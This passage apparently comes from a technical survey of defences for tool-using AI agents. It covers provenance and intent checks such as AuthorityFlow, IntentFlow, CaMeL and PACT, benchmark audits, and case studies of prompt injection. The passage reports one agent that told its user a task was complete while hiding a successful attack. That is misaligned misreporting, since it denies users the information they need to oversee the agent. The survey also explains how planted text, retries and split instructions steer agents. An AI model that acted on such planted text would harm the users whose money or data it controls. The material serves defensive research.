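A plan can also name the permitted source of each value. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a system called AuthGraph that does this. In its example, a user wants a flight and a hotel for a conference. A model that sees only the request and the list of tools specifies that the flight code must come from the flight search. An attacker has planted a false code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to use it in the booking. AuthGraph looks for that code in the raw results of the flight search, does not find it, and blocks the booking. A schema would accept the code, and so would a rule that permits the booking tool without checking where the code came from.

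On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks. The AuthGraph paper excludes attacks that poison the authorized source itself, as the altered bill does, and requests such as "do what the email says". The false Dana also falls under the first exclusion, because one search of the mailbox returns both the real Dana's message and the attacker's.

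### Two tests for each value

AuthorityFlow deals with part of this gap by dividing a tool's result into smaller pieces. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, designed it for attacks that leave the agent's action alone and change only an argument, which they call parameter poisoning. It works in three stages:

1. It separates fields that the system maintains, such as a stored payee record, from text that other people can write, such as a review or a transaction note. From the user's request, it decides which piece may settle which fact, and then freezes that decision so that later text cannot change it.
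2. When the agent proposes a call, it traces each important argument back through the facts that the value depends on and the evidence for each fact.
3. It tests each fact f against its evidence E in two ways.

The first test, S(E, f), is whether the evidence supports the fact. The second, Auth(E, f), is whether the source of the evidence may decide that fact in this task. AuthorityFlow accepts the fact only if both hold:

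V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier who has a stored payee record.

| Evidence offered for the account number | Supports the number? | May decide it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee record, which contains the number | Yes | Yes | Payment goes ahead |
| A transaction note that announces a "new account" | Yes | No | Blocked |
| The payee record, which contains a different number | No | Yes | Blocked |

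Both tests are necessary. Removing the source test raised the attack success rate from 9.03% to 62.50%, and removing the support test raised it to 28.47%. Deciding a source's authority separately for each task mainly helps with benign tasks. Without that step, their success rate fell from 82.64% to 59.72%, because a source that is unreliable for one task may be the one another task needs.

Wang, Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, FactAuthBench, on AgentDojo's simulated settings. It has 144 paired cases, in which the agent does the same task once with no attacker and once with planted text meant to change an argument. These are the results with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as the agent:

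| Defence | Benign task success | User's task completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 3.47% | 93.06% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 25.69% | 69.44% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair of blocked calls | 84.72% | 58.33% | 9.03% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 29.17% | 0.69% |

AuthorityFlow let 13 of the 144 attacks through and CaMeL let one through, but AuthorityFlow completed 119 ordinary tasks and CaMeL only 63. CaMeL is probably the better choice for an agent that sends bank transfers, even though it completes fewer tasks. An office would soon abandon it for booking meeting rooms, because it fails more than half the time. AuthorityFlow alone also lets an attacker disrupt the work, since the user's task succeeded in only 27.08% of attacked cases. Repairing the blocked call from an authorized source roughly doubled that rate.

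With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 57.64% to 5.56%. The researchers designed the benchmark and the defence together, so other people's attacks may succeed more often. AuthorityFlow also uses a language model to apply its tests. Replacing that model, Qwen3.6-27B, with Llama 3.3 70B raised the attack success rate to 24.31% and lowered benign task success to 62.50%. CaMeL instead uses ordinary code to make its final decision.

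The altered bill still gets past both tests if the user named it as the source of the account number. Under the threat model, attackers cannot change protected records, but a bill that arrives by email is not a protected record.

### Trusted values that the user never meant

A value can come from a trustworthy source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send the quarterly summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The address is real and the directory is trusted, but the user authorized only the manager's address. This can happen with or without an attack, through old email threads, outdated directories or documents planted by an insider.

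Their system, IntentFlow, compares the value itself with the request. A language model turns the request into an intent contract, which lists the authorized action, recipients, paths and other values. A manually maintained directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses, as Ana's register translates "courier" into an account. IntentFlow blocks any authority-bearing value that is neither in the contract nor written in the request. In one configuration, it asks the user to confirm the value instead. It also records a fingerprint of the approved call and checks the call against it just before execution, to catch any change made in between.

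Ameur and colleagues compared IntentFlow with a check of sources alone and with their own simplified versions of Progent and CaMeL. The table shows how many attacks got through and how many ordinary tasks still ran.

| Test | IntentFlow | Sources only | Progent-style | CaMeL-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set: 200 attacks | 24 | 101 | 36 | 74 |
| Main set: 200 ordinary tasks | 200 | 200 | 186 | 200 |
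| Trusted but unauthorized: 50 attacks | 0 | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| Trusted but unauthorized: 50 ordinary tasks | 50 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| Tasks adapted from AgentDojo: 20 attacks | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks adapted from AgentDojo: 20 ordinary tasks | 15 | – | 20 | 15 |

The check of sources alone failed on all 50 trusted values because its policy accepted anything from an internal document. PACT's default rules would rank a result from the company directory below USER, so PACT would refuse both the legal team's address and the manager's as recipients. Ameur and colleagues did not run PACT. Their result shows that comparing values is useful because it can accept the manager's address and refuse the legal team's when both come from the same directory.

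The Progent-style check compares better with IntentFlow on the tasks adapted from AgentDojo than in the second test. Its simple list of permitted domains stopped 19 of 20 attacks and let every ordinary task run. IntentFlow stopped all 20 attacks but refused five ordinary tasks because its hand-made directory resolved a name to a different address. With so few attacks, the difference between 19 and 20 is not statistically significant.

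#### Queries and content

IntentFlow blocked all 34 attacks on database queries in the main set. It relied on a syntax-tree check that refuses writes, unions and stacked statements; without that check, 24 of the attacks got through. A query for customer 1043 instead of 1042 contains none of these, so the result does not show whether IntentFlow would catch a valid query that reads the wrong row.

IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments but only eight of the 32 attacks on content or payload fields. Those eight targeted event dates, while all 24 attacks on email subjects, event descriptions and file contents succeeded. No other attacks succeeded, so the overall attack success rate of 12% depends on how many content attacks the researchers chose to include.

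Some of these fields can change what a system does, as the configuration files in Cursor showed. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) treats file contents, code changes, SQL and build settings as dangerous unless a validator has approved the exact effect they will have. Its design also requires permission for the call itself, so planted text cannot cause a second payment to the right person. In 400 trials with a coding agent, no unauthorized change got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Someone still has to write a validator that can judge the effect, which is easier for a change to one setting than for a new program.

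#### What the results assume

The researchers gave IntentFlow several things that a real deployment would have to work out:

- **Intent.** The contracts in the main tests were correct by assumption. When a model wrote them for 400 tasks instead, none of the decisions changed, but Ameur and colleagues conclude that these tasks were too easy to test this step.
- **Injection labels.** IntentFlow knew which documents contained planted text, except in the test of trusted values, which had no such documents.
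- **Roles.** The researchers declared the role of every argument. When software inferred roles for 150 arguments from six outside services, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones.
- **Confirmation.** When IntentFlow asked the user, the simulated user always answered correctly.

The missed roles could matter a great deal, because an argument without the right role skips the strict check. If the misses were spread evenly, about 35 of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments would have faced only the looser rule for content. If three-quarters of those succeeded, the same rate as for content attacks, the overall attack success rate would roughly double, to 25%. This crude estimate suggests that the role labels deserve as much scrutiny as the strict check.

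IntentFlow also completed more ordinary tasks when it asked the user for confirmation. In a separate test of requests that name a service by an alias, it completed 14 of 30 tasks without asking and 28 of 30 when it asked and every answer was correct.

The only live agent in the study used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. It proposed a bad call in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. The controlled tests started with a bad call already written, so the 12% is the share of bad calls the check misses. The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on how often the model makes such a call.

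### When an evaluation measures the wrong thing

These percentages are only as good as the tests behind them. In September 2026, Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an existing benchmark for planted instructions and found four faults, each of which produced a believable number:

1. **Undelivered attacks.** The test software silently dropped 39 of 43 planted texts, yet counted each run as an attack.
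2. **Scoring by tool name.** An attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. An agent that ran an honest database query could therefore count as hijacked.
3. **Blaming the defence.** When an ordinary task failed because a file was missing, the benchmark recorded that the defence had blocked it.
4. **No record of calls.** The software saved only overall percentages, so nobody could find the other three faults from the results.

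Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by checking the arguments instead of the tool's name, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a published attack success rate of 62.8%, but in a corrected test it read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. Shaw warns that this does not make the model safe, because the attacks were fixed and fairly subtle, and a cruder or better-tuned text might succeed.

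He distinguishes a schema-valid test, which the software can load and run, from a measurement-valid one, which can observe what it is meant to measure. His replacement software will not start unless the planted text is in a real location that the task will lead the agent to read, the ordinary task is possible in the simulated setting, and the attacker's goal refers to tools and data that exist. It scores an attack by its arguments and saves every call with its result and any decision to block it.

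FactAuthBench meets the requirement on scoring, because an attack succeeds only when the attacker's value appears in a call that ran. Its high attack success rate without a defence also makes a defence's effect easier to see. Ameur and colleagues ran into Shaw's first fault in a pilot of their live test, which they discarded because a defect had hidden most of the documents, so the model almost never saw the planted value. They also published their decision logs, in which they had found two errors in how IntentFlow compared values.

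Defences are also harder to compare on better models, because fewer attacks succeed. With no defence, only one of 43 attacks succeeded against Shaw's one frontier model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, which is too few for a test of this size to rank defences. The test did reveal a drawback of using a second model as a judge, which stopped no additional attack and raised the share of ordinary tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5%. The agent also didn't tell the user about the one successful attack, reporting only that the task was complete.

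### Attackers who know about the check

Nearly all of these results come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues discuss twelve earlier defences that worked on the model or its input. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the strongest adaptive attacks still succeed against even the most robust current models with no added defences.

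Fixed rules at the tool call should be harder to defeat. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attack success in coding tasks rises from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer on the hundredth attempt as on the first, as long as the tags it receives are correct. AuthorityFlow has less of this advantage because it relies on a language model's judgements.

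There is little direct evidence on how well these checks withstand attacks designed to beat them. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point, with a single attack template and a weak model. Progent also doesn't track sources, so the test doesn't cover provenance checks. Fan and colleagues tried 25 attacks designed with knowledge of PACT, and none succeeded, but PACT had correct tags in that test. Against IntentFlow, 4 of 42 such attacks succeeded, all by hiding the attacker's data in content fields. Ameur and colleagues strengthened IntentFlow with those families of attack in mind, so new ones may do better.

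An attacker who cannot change the rule will probably try to corrupt the tags. For example, the attacker could get the user to paste planted text into the request, which gives that text the user's level of trust. PACT, AuthorityFlow and IntentFlow all trust the request, so none of them would detect this. IntentFlow also treats any fragment of the request as user-provided, even if planted text contains the same fragment.

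### Use in products

Some products already check the source of one kind of argument. Anthropic's `web_fetch` does this for web addresses, and a temporal rule in Amazon's AgentCore can do it for a transfer's destination account. Both checks are simpler than PACT or CaMeL because the permitted source is the same for every task.

The record is sparser for more general systems. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES, which labels data by trust and secrecy and checks the labels before a call. It treats unlabeled sources as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label one, the agent is exposed without any error. PACT's automatic pipeline assigns low trust by default to tools that read outside text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes CaMeL for companies that cannot retrain the models they buy, since it adds a policy layer around the model without changing it.

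## Why no schema could have rejected these calls

PACT, CaMeL and IntentFlow all use information from outside the call, either the user's request or a record of where each value came from. A schema validator has only the call and the schema, which the developer usually wrote before any user made a request. Even with a carefully written schema, the validator can't reliably separate wanted calls from unwanted ones.

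### One call, two requests

Suppose an agent makes this call, with an address from the company directory:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "legal-team@company.com",
    "subject": "Q3 summary",
    "body": "The Q3 summary is below."
  }
}
```

If the user asked the agent to send the summary to the legal team, the call is correct. If the user said "my manager", the agent has picked the wrong entry, as in the example from Ameur and colleagues. The call is identical in both cases, so a program that receives only the call must give the same answer. Refusing the call would block an email the user wanted in the first case, and allowing it would send the legal team a summary meant for the manager in the second.

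In symbols, let f(c) be the decision on call c, and let W(c, r) be 1 if request r authorized the call and 0 if it did not. For the requests r₁ (legal team) and r₂ (manager),

W(c, r₁) = 1 and W(c, r₂) = 0,

so f(c) is wrong for one of them. The proof assumes nothing about f except that its only input is c. It therefore covers a stricter pattern, a longer blocklist, and even a language model that reads the call without the request.

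A risk score doesn't avoid the problem. If a check allows this call with probability p, it refuses the wanted email with probability 1 − p and allows the unwanted one with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A check that stopped 90% of the unwanted emails would also stop 90% of the wanted ones.

A check that allows every email to a legal team will still usually be right, because most of those emails are meant for that team. Its accuracy on ordinary emails offers little protection against an attacker, who can produce the unwanted call on purpose.

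Fan and colleagues' theorem for PACT covers monitors that track where values came from but apply one rule to the whole call. A separate rule for each argument solves that case but not this one, because the address came from the company directory both times. Catching the malicious call requires comparing the address with the request.

Ameur and colleagues included five attacks that reuse a value the user had authorized for a different purpose. A check of sources alone let all five through, and their Progent-style check let four through. IntentFlow stopped all five by comparing the value with the request. Five cases are too few to measure how well these defenses work, but the results on the main set of 200 attacks support the same argument. Neither a list of permitted tools nor a check that the tool matched the requested action stopped any of the 200, because the attacks used the right tool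 with a wrong value.

### When the request is the same too

Comparing a call with the user's request does not always show whether the call is right. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Dana the minutes when a message in the mailbox gives a new address for her. Sending the minutes to that address is right only if Dana wrote the message, but the request and the call are the same whether she or an attacker wrote it.

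A source record of "mailbox" fits both cases, so the record needs more detail. In a separate test, Ameur and colleagues placed a block of outside text inside a trusted document in each of 40 attacks. The check that used only sources treated the whole document as trusted and allowed all 40.

The outside world can also change between two identical calls. An agent that installs a package by name may get legitimate code on Monday and, on Tuesday, a malicious version published overnight from the maintainer's stolen account. The user typed the package's name both times, so a check of the request and the source would accept both calls. Authorization of intent does not cover this case, which requires checking the package itself or running it in a sandbox.

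How much of this information a check can use depends on where it runs. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an authorization check and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model can use the task and the earlier steps, but an agent with another route to the tool can bypass it. A check at the service that owns the data is harder to bypass, but often has no information beyond whose credential came with the call. The identical-call problem is therefore worst at the tool server, unless the application passes on some record of the request.

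### A new schema for each request

A developer could answer that the schema can change with each request. For the request about the manager, a program could write a schema that permits only `manager@company.com` as the recipient, and the validator would then reject the legal team's address. In Ana's reply tool, a program likewise fills in the ticket's thread before the agent starts.

This works, and the proof no longer applies because the schema now depends on the request. But the program decides who may receive the email when it turns "my manager" into an address, and the validator enforces that decision whether or not it is correct. In two of the test tasks used by Ameur and colleagues, the intent contract mistakenly listed the attacker's web address as authorized. A check that compared arguments only with the contract allowed both attacks. IntentFlow blocked them because it also looked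 up the address in a separate registry.

The program can avoid such decisions by permitting only values that appear word for word in the request, but people don't always write requests that way. Under that rule, the CaMeL-style check refused 16 of 50 ordinary tasks, 13 because the user had named a service by an alias and three because the user had referred to a person indirectly. IntentFlow accepted all 50, using two hand-made lists with a total of 123 aliases. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives a task's limits from the user's own words, and warn that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for wider limits than the user intended. A security review of such a system should concentrate on the program that writes the limits.

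The call could also include the user's request, for example in an argument called `reason`. The model would write that argument, so planted text could supply a convincing reason. Trusted code could copy in the user's exact words instead, but standard JSON Schema cannot compare one argument with another or check whether an address belongs to somebody's manager.

### Patterns that exclude bad values

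Schemas can also exclude values known to be harmful. Let S be the set of values that the schema accepts and K the set of values that would serve the attacker. The schema stops the attack only if

S ∩ K = ∅.

The developer fixes S first, and the attacker can then add to K by registering a domain, opening an account or publishing a package. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter names under `.com` alone, and a list of a million malicious domains excludes fewer than one in 100 million of them.

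An allowlist is a defence because it makes S small, and an attacker may then find no useful value in it. Somebody has to authorize every value on the list in advance, so the list also rejects legitimate values that nobody thought of.

Excluding certain inputs works well when an attack needs a particular form. A ban on leading hyphens, for example, would have stopped the file-overwriting attack on Anthropic's Git server. A schema can also block lookalike letters and invisible characters in an address by restricting it to plain ASCII characters. But a thief's account number need not have any unusual feature that a pattern could exclude.

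Shaw tested a checker of this general kind, written in ordinary code. It refuses destructive SQL and paths that lead outside a folder, and it limits the addresses an agent may use. One attack succeeded against gpt-5.6-terra both with and without the checker. None succeeded under another defence, which classifies the user's request and then offers the agent only the tools that the request needs. A difference of one attack is too small to rank the two defences, but the second one uses the user's request, which a schema doesn't take into account.

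### A model that refuses

The agent's own model has the user's request in its context, so it has information that could distinguish a malicious call from an identical legitimate one. A good enough model could notice that a coding question doesn't require a payment. In Zscaler's test, 22 of 26 models did not pay for the fake licence.

A model's error rate depends heavily on how the attacker words the planted text. Ameur and colleagues tried five styles on GPT-4o mini, and 16 of the model's 17 bad calls came from the style that split the instruction and the value between two documents. That style worked in 73% of the tasks that used it. Disguised characters worked once, while a direct instruction, an appeal to authority or urgency, and a fake tool result never did. An attacker who had found the successful style would keep using it. Newer models probably resist this trick better, but their makers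 can't test every style in advance.

Attackers can also succeed by retrying. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred, on a general prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so some of the benchmark's scenarios seem much harder to attack than others.

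Surapani and colleagues consider training against prompt injection a useful first filter that reduces how often a model proposes an unauthorized call. They argue against making it the final decision because its effect is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. A second model that reviews each call has similar limits, and the one Shaw tested missed the only successful attack.

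The user can also judge a call, and knows the request better than any software does. When Ameur and colleagues let IntentFlow ask for confirmation, it sent 40 of the 50 calls with trusted but unauthorized values to the user instead of blocking them. They count all 40 as stopped because their simulated user never makes a mistake. If real users approved one in five, eight of those calls would go through. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a confirmation prompt show the destination, the arguments and the sources that influenced the call, and let the user edit or narrow the call as well as approve it. They would reserve such prompts for consequential actions.

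### What schema checks do achieve

Schema checks still remove malformed calls with little computation, and software can add further checks on top of them. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulated environment for improving agents' tool calls, in which a language model can optionally compare each call that passes the fixed rules with the descriptions in the schema. This may catch a value that has the right type and the wrong meaning, but the descriptions are normally the same for every request.

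Schemas also reduce the number of calls that need a harder decision. If a payment tool accepts only three registered payees instead of any account number, software only has to check whether the user meant the packaging supplier, the courier or the web host.

Separate, typed fields make that later comparison more reliable. An early version of IntentFlow compared a list of participants as a single string, so an attacker's address added to the list could pass. Ameur and colleagues fixed this by comparing the items one at a time. A schema that declares a list of single addresses supports this, but an agent that sends email through a shell command may put the address anywhere in the text.

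Surapani and colleagues suggest building more of these distinctions into tools. An email tool could separate drafting from sending, and recipients the user approved from those the model inferred. A database tool could separate queries that return totals from queries that read sensitive columns. A rule can then block sending to an inferred recipient while still letting the agent prepare the draft.

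### The seven cases compared

The table gives one documented case for each kind of attack. "Earliest check" leaves aside filters that try to recognize hostile text.

| Case | Argument | What a schema check could confirm | What made the value harmful | Earliest check that could have caught it | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software licence | Checkout link and amount | A valid link and a positive number | The payment went to a scammer | A list of the tools the task needs, fixed before the agent reads the page | An altered bill that the user asked the agent to pay |
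| EchoLeak | Image address in Copilot's answer | Nothing, because there was no tool call | The address contained company data, and a permitted host forwarded it | A refusal to load addresses that were not already public | A few bits per visit, through the choice of a public address |
| Published API key | Path of a configuration file | A text string | The file held a key, which the agent later published | A limit that hides the file from the publishing step | A secret that nobody has identified as one |
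| Cursor settings file | Path and new text of the file | Two text strings | Cursor started the program named in the text | Approval before any write to a file that the editor obeys | A change to the script that an approved entry starts |
| Hostile Git repository | Repository address | A well-formed address | Git ran a script from the fetched files | A clone tool that never fetches submodules | The project's own install scripts |
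| Supabase support ticket | SQL query | A text string | The query read a table of tokens that the developer had not asked about | A database role with no access to that table | Another customer's row in a permitted table |
| Azure DevOps review | Page identifier and comment text | Well-formed identifiers and free text | The comment showed the page to someone who was not allowed to read it | An access token limited to the project under review | A false review on the right pull request |

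Adam and colleagues tested the limit on the publishing step against a recording of their own case. Cursor has since added approval for new settings files. The other checks in that column are based on how each attack worked.

A schema that accepts the honest version of each call also accepts the harmful one. A stricter schema could have refused some of these calls, but it would have refused honest calls too. For example, a list of registered payees would block payment for the fake licence, but it would also block payment for a genuine licence from a new vendor.

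#### Destinations and objects

In the licence scam and EchoLeak, the harm came from where the money or data went. Software can check a destination against a list, the request or a record of sources, and most of the defences that did well in tests make one of these checks.

A destination check is less useful for the Cursor and Git cases, where the harm came from what other software did with a file. The repository's address may be the one the user typed, and if a user asks an agent to update Cursor's MCP configuration, the path is authorized. PACT's default rules treat a file's text as content that may come from anywhere, so a planted `command` line would pass unless somebody had given that text a stricter role. Fan and colleagues say that PACT doesn't cover harmful text in a permitted content field, or a dangerous tool that the model calls with trusted values. They also note that an argument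 named `query` may be content in a search tool and a command in a database tool, so each tool needs its own roles.

The published key is a case of the same kind, because the file's contents made the copy dangerous.

#### The sequence

Only the Azure DevOps leak depended entirely on a sequence of calls. The reviewer could read the confidential page, and posting a comment was part of the review. The agent had to do both to show the page to the contributor.

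The Supabase demonstration also took several steps, but SQL can copy rows from one table to another in a single statement, so a check on one query could find the whole attack. The agent that published a key also took two steps, but a scan of the folder just before publishing has a fair chance of finding the key, since many keys have a recognizable format. A paragraph from a confidential page looks like any other paragraph, so software can identify it as confidential only with a record of the earlier read.

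#### Cases without an attacker's text

Planted text steered the agent in the licence, EchoLeak, Cursor, Supabase and Azure DevOps cases. No attacker was involved when an agent published the key. The Git attack needs a hostile repository, but the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model if the user asks for that repository by name. The wrong address for "my manager" can come from an outdated directory.

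Even a perfect filter for hostile instructions would find nothing in these cases, because they contain none. Comparing the call with the user's request would have caught the wrong manager, but not the published key, because the user had asked the agent both to copy the file and to publish the project.
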